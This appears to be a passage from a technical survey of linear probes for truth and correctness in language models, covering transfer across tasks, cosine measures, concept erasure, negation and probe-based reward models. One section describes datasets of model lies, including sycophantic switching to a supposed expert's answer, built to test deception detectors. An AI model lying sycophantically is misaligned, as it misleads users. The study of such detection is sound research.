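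Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether such probes also work on questions. They trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about six topics, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed compound statements, exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions. All four transferred. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, as the recovery claim predicts if simple statements reveal the direction more cleanly. The difference may also arise because MMLU's 57 subjects make it a poor training set.

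As a control, Bao and colleagues trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes relied on something the network had learned. They also found that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they used a low threshold for successful transfer, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

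The benefit on trivia was modest. Of the answers Llama-3.1-8B generated, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. The probe therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

*Social Priors* (2026) has evidence that a truth direction can survive fine-tuning. It fits one direction to Qwen3-32B's activations on statements about cities and translations, along with their negations. When applied unchanged inside 15 models, the direction had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 new statements, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. A fine-tuned judge may therefore still contain a usable truth direction even if its output head relies on something else. However, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the direction's median true-positive rate was only 0.50.

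### Detecting a model's own wrong answers

Probes transfer less well when they have to detect a model's own mistakes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions from ten datasets and trained probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes read only the answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics.

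Most of the transfer results were above 0.5, but they were weak evidence of a general signal because the probes rarely beat an output-only baseline on unfamiliar datasets. Orgad and colleagues' baseline scored each answer by its least confident token. The probes beat it mostly when the datasets needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. The researchers concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific" and that models encode several notions of truth.

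When measuring transfer, they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so a probe that ranked the answers backwards and scored 0.3 counted as 0.7. This can only make transfer look better, so it doesn't explain why transfer was poor. However, matching the baseline does not show that a probe uses the same information, since the probe and the baseline can be wrong about different answers.

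A more basic difficulty is that a model may represent a wrong answer as true. If it has learned a false fact, a direction that tracks what it represents as true should put the resulting wrong answer on the true side. A probe that detects the error must then rely on other information, such as signs that the question was hard, and those signs could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a general error detector than against a general direction for the truth of statements.

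Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also studied models' own answers, using seven datasets. In their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. They compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 between two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Across pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

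"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these angles. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be a marked resemblance. But Azizian and colleagues found the same pattern with sparse probes, which use only a few activations. For most pairs of datasets, the sparse probes shared less than 15% of their activations.

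Training on several datasets did not solve the problem, since a probe trained on six of the seven did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained directly on that dataset. The best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions also fell short, even with weights chosen using labels from the seventh dataset. Six datasets may be too few, since Liu and colleagues improved transfer to unfamiliar tasks by training on dozens.

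When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. They argue that the seven directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another when added. This doesn't follow, because if all seven probes had found the same direction, their sum would point the same way and work just as well. But since most of these probes did not transfer, the result suggests that the joint probe is several task-specific directions added together.

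### Truth that a probe can read but not recover

The clearest example of a probe failing to transfer comes from statements about a single subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi gave Llama-3.1-8B statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. On new lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of five had an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57. So the model's activations contained information about the truth of the harder statements, but the probe trained on the easier ones did not detect it.

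The researchers attribute the failure to the number of steps needed to check a statement. With two cities, the model doesn't really need to count because it can compare two facts. But the researchers could not rule out an effect of statement length, since longer lists also make longer statements.

Recovery also depended on the prompt. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities when the model read bare statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked it to judge them. For these facts, the directions found with and without the question "Is the following correct?" were nearly at right angles. A probe trained with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even on the same statements.

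### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a general direction can exist when transfer fails. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
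- ethical, such as whether a described action is wrong

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had given an opinion. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest examples, the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

In the other dataset, called expectation-inverted, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, a true statement counts as the lie. Three existing deception tests brought the total to ten domains.

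Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, and the probes were logistic regressions on its activations at layer 33, averaged over the response.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Either dataset of lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
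| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, about as well as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. They chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five truth types, so the scores in that part of the matrix are probably slightly inflated, but this choice does not explain the failure on lies.

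The sycophancy result has other possible causes. An expert's disagreement in the prompt may change the model's estimate of the right answer, in which case its new answer is not a lie and a truth probe should accept it. The examples also differ greatly in format, since the truth datasets contain short facts while the sycophancy prompts contain a biography and a multiple-choice question. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the same template for sycophancy and factual lying, and finds partly aligned directions, with cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 in the attention heads most involved in both. It also attributes another study's finding of limited overlap to differences in prompt format.

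The expectation-inverted dataset is the most revealing because its labels reverse factual truth. A probe that tracked factual truth should rank nearly every pair backwards, giving an AUROC close to 0. The probes trained on the five truth types scored about 0.55, so under this prompt they tracked neither factual truth nor the researchers' notion of honesty. The joint probe succeeded on this dataset, so it must have ranked false statements above true ones here, while doing the opposite on the five truth types. Its direction therefore does not represent factual truth, but it could represent something like saying what the context calls for, or a mixture of several properties.

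### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree. For most pairs of domains it was near zero, including definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect. They replaced it with a version that takes account of how much the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

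Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Replacing $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine.

For example, suppose a network has two uncorrelated activations with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$. Their ordinary cosine is $(1 - 100)/101 = -0.98$, so they appear to point in almost opposite directions. Their covariance-weighted cosine is $(100 - 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98$. The probes disagree only about the second activation, which hardly varies, so they rank nearly all examples the same way. Real activations also vary unevenly, and in the 70B model, fewer than about 100 of the 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation.

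The covariance-weighted cosine is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If $w_B$ is a good probe for the target and $w_A$ gives similar scores, then $w_A$ must also be a good probe for the target. In a linear fit across pairs of domains, the covariance-weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives the relationship mathematically. Let $s$ be the difference between a probe's average scores for the two classes on the target data, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. Let $z$ be the value of $s$ for the best possible linear probe. When the two classes are equally common, the paper's lemmas imply that the covariance-weighted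 cosine between the two probes is

$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{s\sqrt{4 + z^2}}{z\sqrt{4 + s^2}}.$$

With $z = 4$, cosines of 0, 0.50, 0.79 and 1 correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and nearly 1. These points lie close to a straight line, so a linear fit works well.

So the 98% mostly restates the transfer failure rather than explaining it, since a probe that gives different scores from the target's own probe will usually have a lower AUROC. It does weaken the argument from angles. The low ordinary cosines that Azizian and colleagues measured are not good evidence that their probes detect different things, although the transfers still failed.

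### Removing directions one at a time

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues used a procedure called stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). They first train a probe on all the domains. If its direction is $v$, scaled to length 1, they remove it from every list of activations $h$:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

They then train a new probe on what remains and repeat, which gives a series of orthogonal directions. After five rounds, they remove directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally train probes on each domain separately.

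The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate depending on the domain, and the next four also worked across all domains. The probes trained at the end were accurate on their own domains and close to chance on the others. This shows that the same network contains both general and domain-specific directions. An ordinary probe trained on one domain can mix the two, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture.

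The number of general directions found depends partly on the procedure, so the five may not be separate representations of truth. Logistic regression usually finds a direction that differs from the mass-mean direction, so removing the direction it finds leaves some difference between the average true and average false activations, which the next probe can use. As Marks and Tegmark explain, removing the mass-mean direction would have made the averages equal and left nothing for a linear classifier to use.

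A second experiment used LEACE, a concept-erasure method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label. When the researchers erased truth for one of the five types and retrained the probes, accuracy on that type fell to chance, while the other probes still worked on their own domains. Those domains therefore had information about truth outside the erased part. But some probes stopped transferring to domains where they had previously worked, and which transfers failed depended on what had been erased. This suggests that groups of domains share some directions without all ten relying on the same one.

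### One concept or several directions added together

A joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general concept than it seems, because the probe can also succeed when the datasets share no feature. Suppose a network has two activations, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and their averages for false statements are the negatives of their averages for true ones. In one version, the first activation represents truth and the second is a cue whose relationship to truth reverses between datasets. In the other, each dataset has its own feature.

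| | Shared concept and a cue | Two separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Average true statement, dataset 1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Average true statement, dataset 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Direction found by the joint probe | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| AUROC of each single-dataset probe on its own data | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| AUROC of each single-dataset probe on the other data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of the joint probe on both | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

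The results are identical because the second version is the first one rotated by 45 degrees and reflected. No linear probe trained and tested on these two datasets could distinguish the two versions. In the shared-concept version, a general direction exists, but recovering it from either dataset alone fails completely. So neither a transfer result of 0.50 nor a good joint probe shows whether a general direction exists.

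Finding a direction that works on more datasets is weaker evidence for a single truth feature than we might expect. A direction that gives true statements the higher average score in every dataset exists whenever the datasets' mass-mean directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Ten domains' directions in a space of 8,192 activations will nearly always be linearly independent. Noise limits how accurate such a direction can be, but when results on each domain are near-perfect, a direction that combines separate features could still be accurate. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones.

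A better test is to try the joint probe on a domain left out of training. If the probe has found a shared concept, it should work on a new domain that involves that concept, while a sum of specific features should work only if the new domain uses one of them. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the ten domains in its training data, so their test does not distinguish these cases. When Azizian and colleagues left out a whole task, transfer was poor. The two studies used different models, and Azizian and colleagues used their probes to detect models' own mistakes, so the results may not conflict.

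Even if a general direction exists, whether a probe trained on one source recovers it needs a separate test. A developer can compare that probe's scores with those of a joint probe by using the covariance-weighted cosine on the target data, which requires no target labels. A low value means the narrow probe has not found the joint direction, so its advantage over a fine-tuned model must have another cause. A high value means only that the two probes rank the examples similarly.

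## Looking for a direction for response quality

A reward model scores responses, which can be good or bad for reasons other than truth. Even if a language model has a general truth direction, that direction can explain a reward probe's success only to the extent that better responses are also truer. Probes find usable signals of correctness, but mostly within one kind of task. The evidence for a direction that tracks human preference is much weaker.

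### Correctness, instruction-following and preference

Suppose a user writes, "In one word, what is the capital of Australia?"

| Response | Correct? | Follows the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | No | Yes |
| The capital is Canberra, although many people expect it to be Sydney. | Yes | No |

A direction for correctness should rank "Sydney" last, while a direction for instruction-following should rank the full sentence last. Some people would still prefer the full sentence because it is friendlier or more informative, so neither property determines which response people prefer.

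Researchers can measure the first two properties separately. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) counts a response as following an instruction if it is a valid type of answer, even a wrong one, so "Sydney" would pass. *SAIF* (2025) describes current understanding of how models represent instructions as limited, and a single added direction as a coarse tool for something as complicated as an instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tested whether, in robot-control models, a probe's accuracy at finding an instruction's target predicted success at carrying out the instruction. Higher accuracy went with more success, but with only 15 scenes the correlations were not significant.

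Preference combines several properties, but it could still be a single direction. If people always valued correctness and length in the same proportions, preference would be a weighted sum of the two, and a weighted sum of directions is also a direction. This no longer works if the weights depend on the prompt. Let $c$ measure correctness and $l$ length, and suppose people rate explanations by $c + l$ and answers to quick questions by $c - l$. A linear probe trained only on explanations would learn the weights $(1, 1)$ and score the longer of two correct answers to a quick question higher, although people prefer the shorter one. A probe trained on an equal mixture would learn $(1, 0)$ and score both answers the same. The GENIES shift from short to long responses is an extreme case of such a change in weights.

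A network could avoid the problem by weighting the features differently for each prompt and storing only the resulting estimate of overall response quality along one direction. Finding a direction for correctness would not show that the network does this.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Some correctness probes read only the question. *No Answer Needed* computes a mass-mean direction at the last token of trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the questions each model later answered correctly as positive examples. The paper compares this direction with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that reads an outside model's encoding of the question. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

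| Test questions | Direction | Stated confidence | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (source) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The direction transferred well to other factual questions and to simple arithmetic, but it was barely better than chance on the word problems, however much trivia data the researchers used. It also did not always outperform stated confidence. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

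The researchers suggest that the direction may represent confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest, and the highest-scoring wrong answers often missed a birth year by only a few years.

A probe of this kind cannot serve as a reward model, because it gives every response to the same question the same score. The same is true of the probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which predicts whether a model will solve a programming task. Its AUROC was 0.881 on new tasks from the same benchmark, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To control for length, the researchers subtracted from each activation the part linearly predictable from prompt length. The same control would suit a reward probe, with response length in place of prompt length.

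A model's success may also not be encoded as a direction when it reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicting GPT-OSS-20B's success at its highest reasoning setting had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small non-linear probe reached 0.76.

### Checking answers during reasoning

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent the correctness of answers they have already reached. Zhang and colleagues split models' written reasoning into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the answers by comparing them with the known solutions. The probes read the last layer at the end of each chunk and could be non-linear, but a linear probe was often good enough. The AUROC results below are for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama. GSM8K, MATH and AIME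 are mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes do not transfer reliably between logic and mathematics, but their AUROC results are better than that suggests. On KnowLogic, the probe trained on MATH came within 0.04 of the probe trained on KnowLogic. On AIME, the KnowLogic probe did as well as the probe trained on AIME. The predicted probabilities transferred much worse, with calibration errors on AIME of 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME. A reward model only has to rank responses, so AUROC matters more here than calibration.

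The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning once an answer looked correct, which cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. So the model often kept working after its activations already indicated a correct answer. Other models do act on such checks. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one type of number puzzle and could stop it from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads.

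Probes on an ordinary Llama model of the same size were much worse at judging its final answers to MATH problems. This suggests that fine-tuning on long reasoning made correctness easier for probes to detect, whereas feature distortion would have made it harder. But the two models also wrote different answers, and one set may have been easier to judge.

Transfer can also depend on which task the probe is trained on. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an error-detection probe trained on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia. The probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on MNLI. If both probes had learned the same general direction, each should have worked on the other's task.

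### A correctness direction from fifty questions

A reward model has to compare different answers to one question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested whether a mass-mean direction could do this. For each of $N = 50$ multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the correct one, then averaged the differences:

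$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(Q_i, A_i^+) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} h(Q_i, w)\Big)$$

$Q_i$ is the question, $A_i^+$ the correct answer and $W_i$ the set of wrong answers. The same question appears on both sides of the subtraction, so features that depend only on the question, such as its difficulty, cancel out. The method then chooses the answer with the highest projection on $\delta$.

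When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the activations for an empty answer, the individual differences agreed with one another much more closely, but the resulting direction mostly indicated that some answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B, it was right on 27.6% of science questions from the ARC dataset, compared with 66.5% for the direction above. Close agreement between examples is therefore not a sign that a direction represents correctness.

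The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer that the model gives the highest probability per token. All rows except the last use the direction fitted on ARC.

| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC science (source) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
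| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA, direction fitted on TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction also works on history, so it isn't limited to one subject. But it considerably hurts performance on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Plausibility is closer than factual correctness to what people mean by a well-written response, so a direction for factual correctness can point away from another part of quality.

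The researchers found low cosine similarities between the directions for different tasks and inferred that models represent several separate notions of correctness. The results on covariance-weighted cosines showed that ordinary cosines are weak evidence for this. The losses on HellaSwag are stronger evidence.

The large gains on TruthfulQA should be interpreted with care. In the baseline, the model is never asked which answer is right, so it can pick a familiar misconception. Correct answers may also share a cautious style, which the direction could pick up from fifty examples. Applying the direction to the answers without their questions would show how much of the gain comes from wording. The researchers argue that a mean cannot overfit to spurious features as a trained probe can, but averaging does not remove spurious features.

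The method failed on free-form answers. A model generated five answers to each trivia question, and the method used the ARC direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of format, since the direction came from short answers and the generated answers were often full sentences. Reward models mostly judge free-form text, so this failure matters more for them than the gains on multiple-choice questions.

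### Hidden states as a cheap reward

A direct comparison with trained reward models comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. Their probe, SWIFT, reads every layer at every token of a solution. From these activations it computes a linear reward $r_t$ for each token and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1, and returns

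$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

They trained it on 6,000 problems from one dataset, with eight solutions to each, and used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 new solutions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the reward model EurusRM-7B with LoRA on the same solutions and tested six reward models without further training. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over three generating models and the three candidate counts.

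| Dataset | SWIFT | Fine-tuned EurusRM | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Imbue (reading code) | 71.7% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.8% | 77.8% | 73.8% |

The probe outperforms the fine-tuned model with about 200,000 to 300,000 parameters, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving a network frozen. SWIFT reads the activations of the model that wrote the solution, so it can use signs of that model's uncertainty that do not appear in the text. EurusRM is a different network and receives only the text. A version of SWIFT that reads only the next-token scores still beat the fine-tuned model, reaching 52.8% on MATH, so some of the advantage may come from ordinary confidence. Guo and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each dataset, and these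 results measure accuracy on familiar tasks rather than transfer.

### A reward model trained on edited captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* comes closest to testing whether one linear probe can judge quality in general. The researchers used frozen Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the probes to score a human-written image caption above an altered copy. Some edits changed a single word, such as the colour of a fence. Others shuffled sentences, attached the end of another caption or substituted the caption of a different image.

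The probe averages one layer's activations over the response tokens to get $\bar h$ and computes $s = w^\top \bar h$. The loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to every pairing of an original with an altered caption in a batch of eight. For plain gradient descent with a fixed penalty on large weights, the researchers show that the final direction satisfies

$$w \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta w^\top d)\, d\big], \qquad d = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-,$$

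where $\beta$ is a constant that scales the scores. When $w = 0$, every pair has the same weight and the right-hand side points along the mass-mean direction. Later in training, the pairs that the probe still gets wrong count for more. (The optimiser they actually used can settle on a somewhat different direction.) The formula shows why the choice of pairs matters so much, since any consistent difference between the two sides can enter $w$.

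The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2B model, 6 below in the 4B model and 12 below in the 8B and 32B models. A probe on the last layer did worse at every size. For the 4B model, it scored 57.5% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 63.3% for the best layer. But the researchers chose the layer by its accuracy on that benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to choose the layer, the difference was only 2.1 points, and for GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, it was 0.4. Reading an earlier layer therefore helps, but probably by less than the 5.8 points measured on Multimodal RewardBench.

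The effect of freezing the network depended on the training pairs. With the 2B model and 15,000 ready-made preference pairs, full fine-tuning scored 68.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, while a linear probe on the frozen network scored 57.7%. With edited captions, the probe matched full fine-tuning. Learning a signal that the network already represents clearly may require only a new linear layer, while learning preferences seems to require changing the network too.

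Multimodal RewardBench also separates general questions where one response is correct from those where people simply prefer one response.

| Judge | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 2B probe | 66.9% | 61.0% |
| 4B probe | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| 8B probe | 73.5% | 63.8% |
| 32B probe | 72.6% | 63.6% |
| 4B model, untrained, using text probability | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 69.0% |

Training raised the 4B model's accuracy by 26 points on correctness but only 6 on preference. All four probes beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on correctness but lost to it on preference. A direction learned from factual errors evidently helps somewhat in predicting preference, but it misses much of what people care about.

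The probes also differed on length, with the 2B probe tending to score shorter responses higher and the 8B probe longer ones, although two-thirds of the training pairs had equal lengths. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, the 2B probe was right 99.8% of the time and the 8B probe 18.7%. The researchers treat both accuracies as artefacts of length and exclude these questions when they compare probes.

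Probes with similar benchmark scores can have different strengths. One probe was trained on edits that CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, could detect, and another on edits it missed. Both scored about 60% on the main categories. On VL-RewardBench, the probe trained on detectable edits was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations, and the other was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. If both had found the same general direction for quality, they should have had similar strengths.

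### A probe that learned who wrote the caption

One of the study's controls replaced the altered captions with model-written captions for the same images and always treated the human caption as the preferred one. The probe scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In all four tests where it chose among 16 generated captions, it picked captions that mentioned an absent object at a higher rate than random choice did.

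The researchers conclude that this probe had learned to distinguish human from machine authors. Their analysis of the loss explains how. Without the restriction to a linear score, the best score for a response $y$ to a prompt and image $x$ is approximately

$$s^\star(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of preferred responses and $q$ that of rejected ones. If people wrote all the preferred responses and a model all the rejected ones, the ratio measures how human a response looks. Both responses in the benchmark pairs came from models, so authorship could not separate them, and whatever looked more human tended to go with the worse response.

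The harm came from the difference in authorship between the two sides, not from machine-written text itself. A probe trained to prefer a model's caption over an altered copy of that caption scored 68.9%, about the same as the one trained on human captions. Many preference datasets could contain a similar difference, for example if the better responses usually come from a stronger model with its own style.

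When an edit introduced an error, every judge scored the original caption higher at least 93% of the time. The study also tested the probes with edits that kept the caption true, where a judge of truth should score each version higher about equally often. The 2B probe came close, scoring the original higher 51.2% of the time. The 8B probe did so only 29.1% of the time, so it must have responded to something else in the edit. A judge based on text probability scored the original higher for 91% of these edits, which suggests that its success with false edits came mostly from favouring the original wording.

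Even so, using the 2B probe to choose among 16 real captions did not reduce hallucinations. A reward model usually has to decide which of several different texts is most accurate, which is harder than noticing one false word in an otherwise identical text.

### How far evidence about truth carries over

The evidence about truth directions applies best to short answers that differ mainly in their facts. Armstrong and colleagues found that a correctness direction transferred between subjects in that setting. The evidence applies less well to free-form answers and difficult problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that asking the model to assess truth did not fix the failures on harder tasks, where true and false statements were not well separated in the activations. A truth direction can account for at most part of instruction-following and preference. Preference datasets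 also differ in what their annotators valued, and the ANCHOR experiments could not separate the effect of those differences from the effect of distorted features.

A developer can test whether truth explains a reward probe's advantage by dividing the target pairs into three groups: pairs whose responses differ only in correctness, pairs where both responses are correct but only one follows the instruction, and pairs whose responses differ only in style or length. A shared concept of truth is a plausible explanation if the probe beats the fine-tuned model mainly on the correctness pairs and a direction fitted on plain true and false statements ranks those pairs similarly. If the advantage appears mainly on the style pairs, it must have another source.

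## Recognizing a probe that follows a spurious feature

A probe may detect a feature that only accompanies correctness and still do well on its source data and some other tasks. Altered examples can expose this. If they reverse the feature's correlation with correctness, the probe's AUROC on them falls below 0.5, while a probe whose direction is irrelevant to them stays near 0.5.

### Negated statements

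Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but changes hardly any of its words, so negation is an easy way to test whether a probe detects truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied this test to a type of probe from earlier work, a small four-layer neural network. They trained the probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for short statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on science facts, a subject missing from the training data, and on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

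| Layer | Science facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negated training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last column were also trained on the original science facts, and they still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. A probe that detected "true and contains no negation" would have fitted the original training data as well as one that detected truth. However, the 550 negated examples made up only about 3% of the new training data, so adding them was a weak attempt to fix the probes.

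Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. One, $t_G$, separates true from false statements of either kind. The other, $t_P$, also separates them but switches sign when the statement contains "not". The activations for a statement are then roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones.

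For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore separates the negated ones by

$$2(t_G + t_P)^\top\, 2(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The mass-mean direction computed from affirmative statements alone ranks negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$ and backwards if $t_P$ is longer. If half of the true and half of the false training statements are negated, $t_P$ cancels and the mass-mean direction is $2t_G$. Training on paired affirmative and negated examples should therefore help more than adding a few negated examples to a large affirmative set.

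In statements about where cities are, $\tau p$ is $+1$ whenever the city and country match, as in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A probe that follows $t_P$ may therefore just be detecting that the two names belong together, rather than whether the statement is true.

The layer-by-layer results in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fit this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more, and in the middle layers the probes worked on negated statements too. The two-dimensional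 pattern may therefore be a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

A developer who chose the layer by accuracy on affirmative statements could easily pick one where the probe reverses on negated ones. Checking each layer on negated copies of the source statements avoids this and needs no new labels, because negation flips the old ones.

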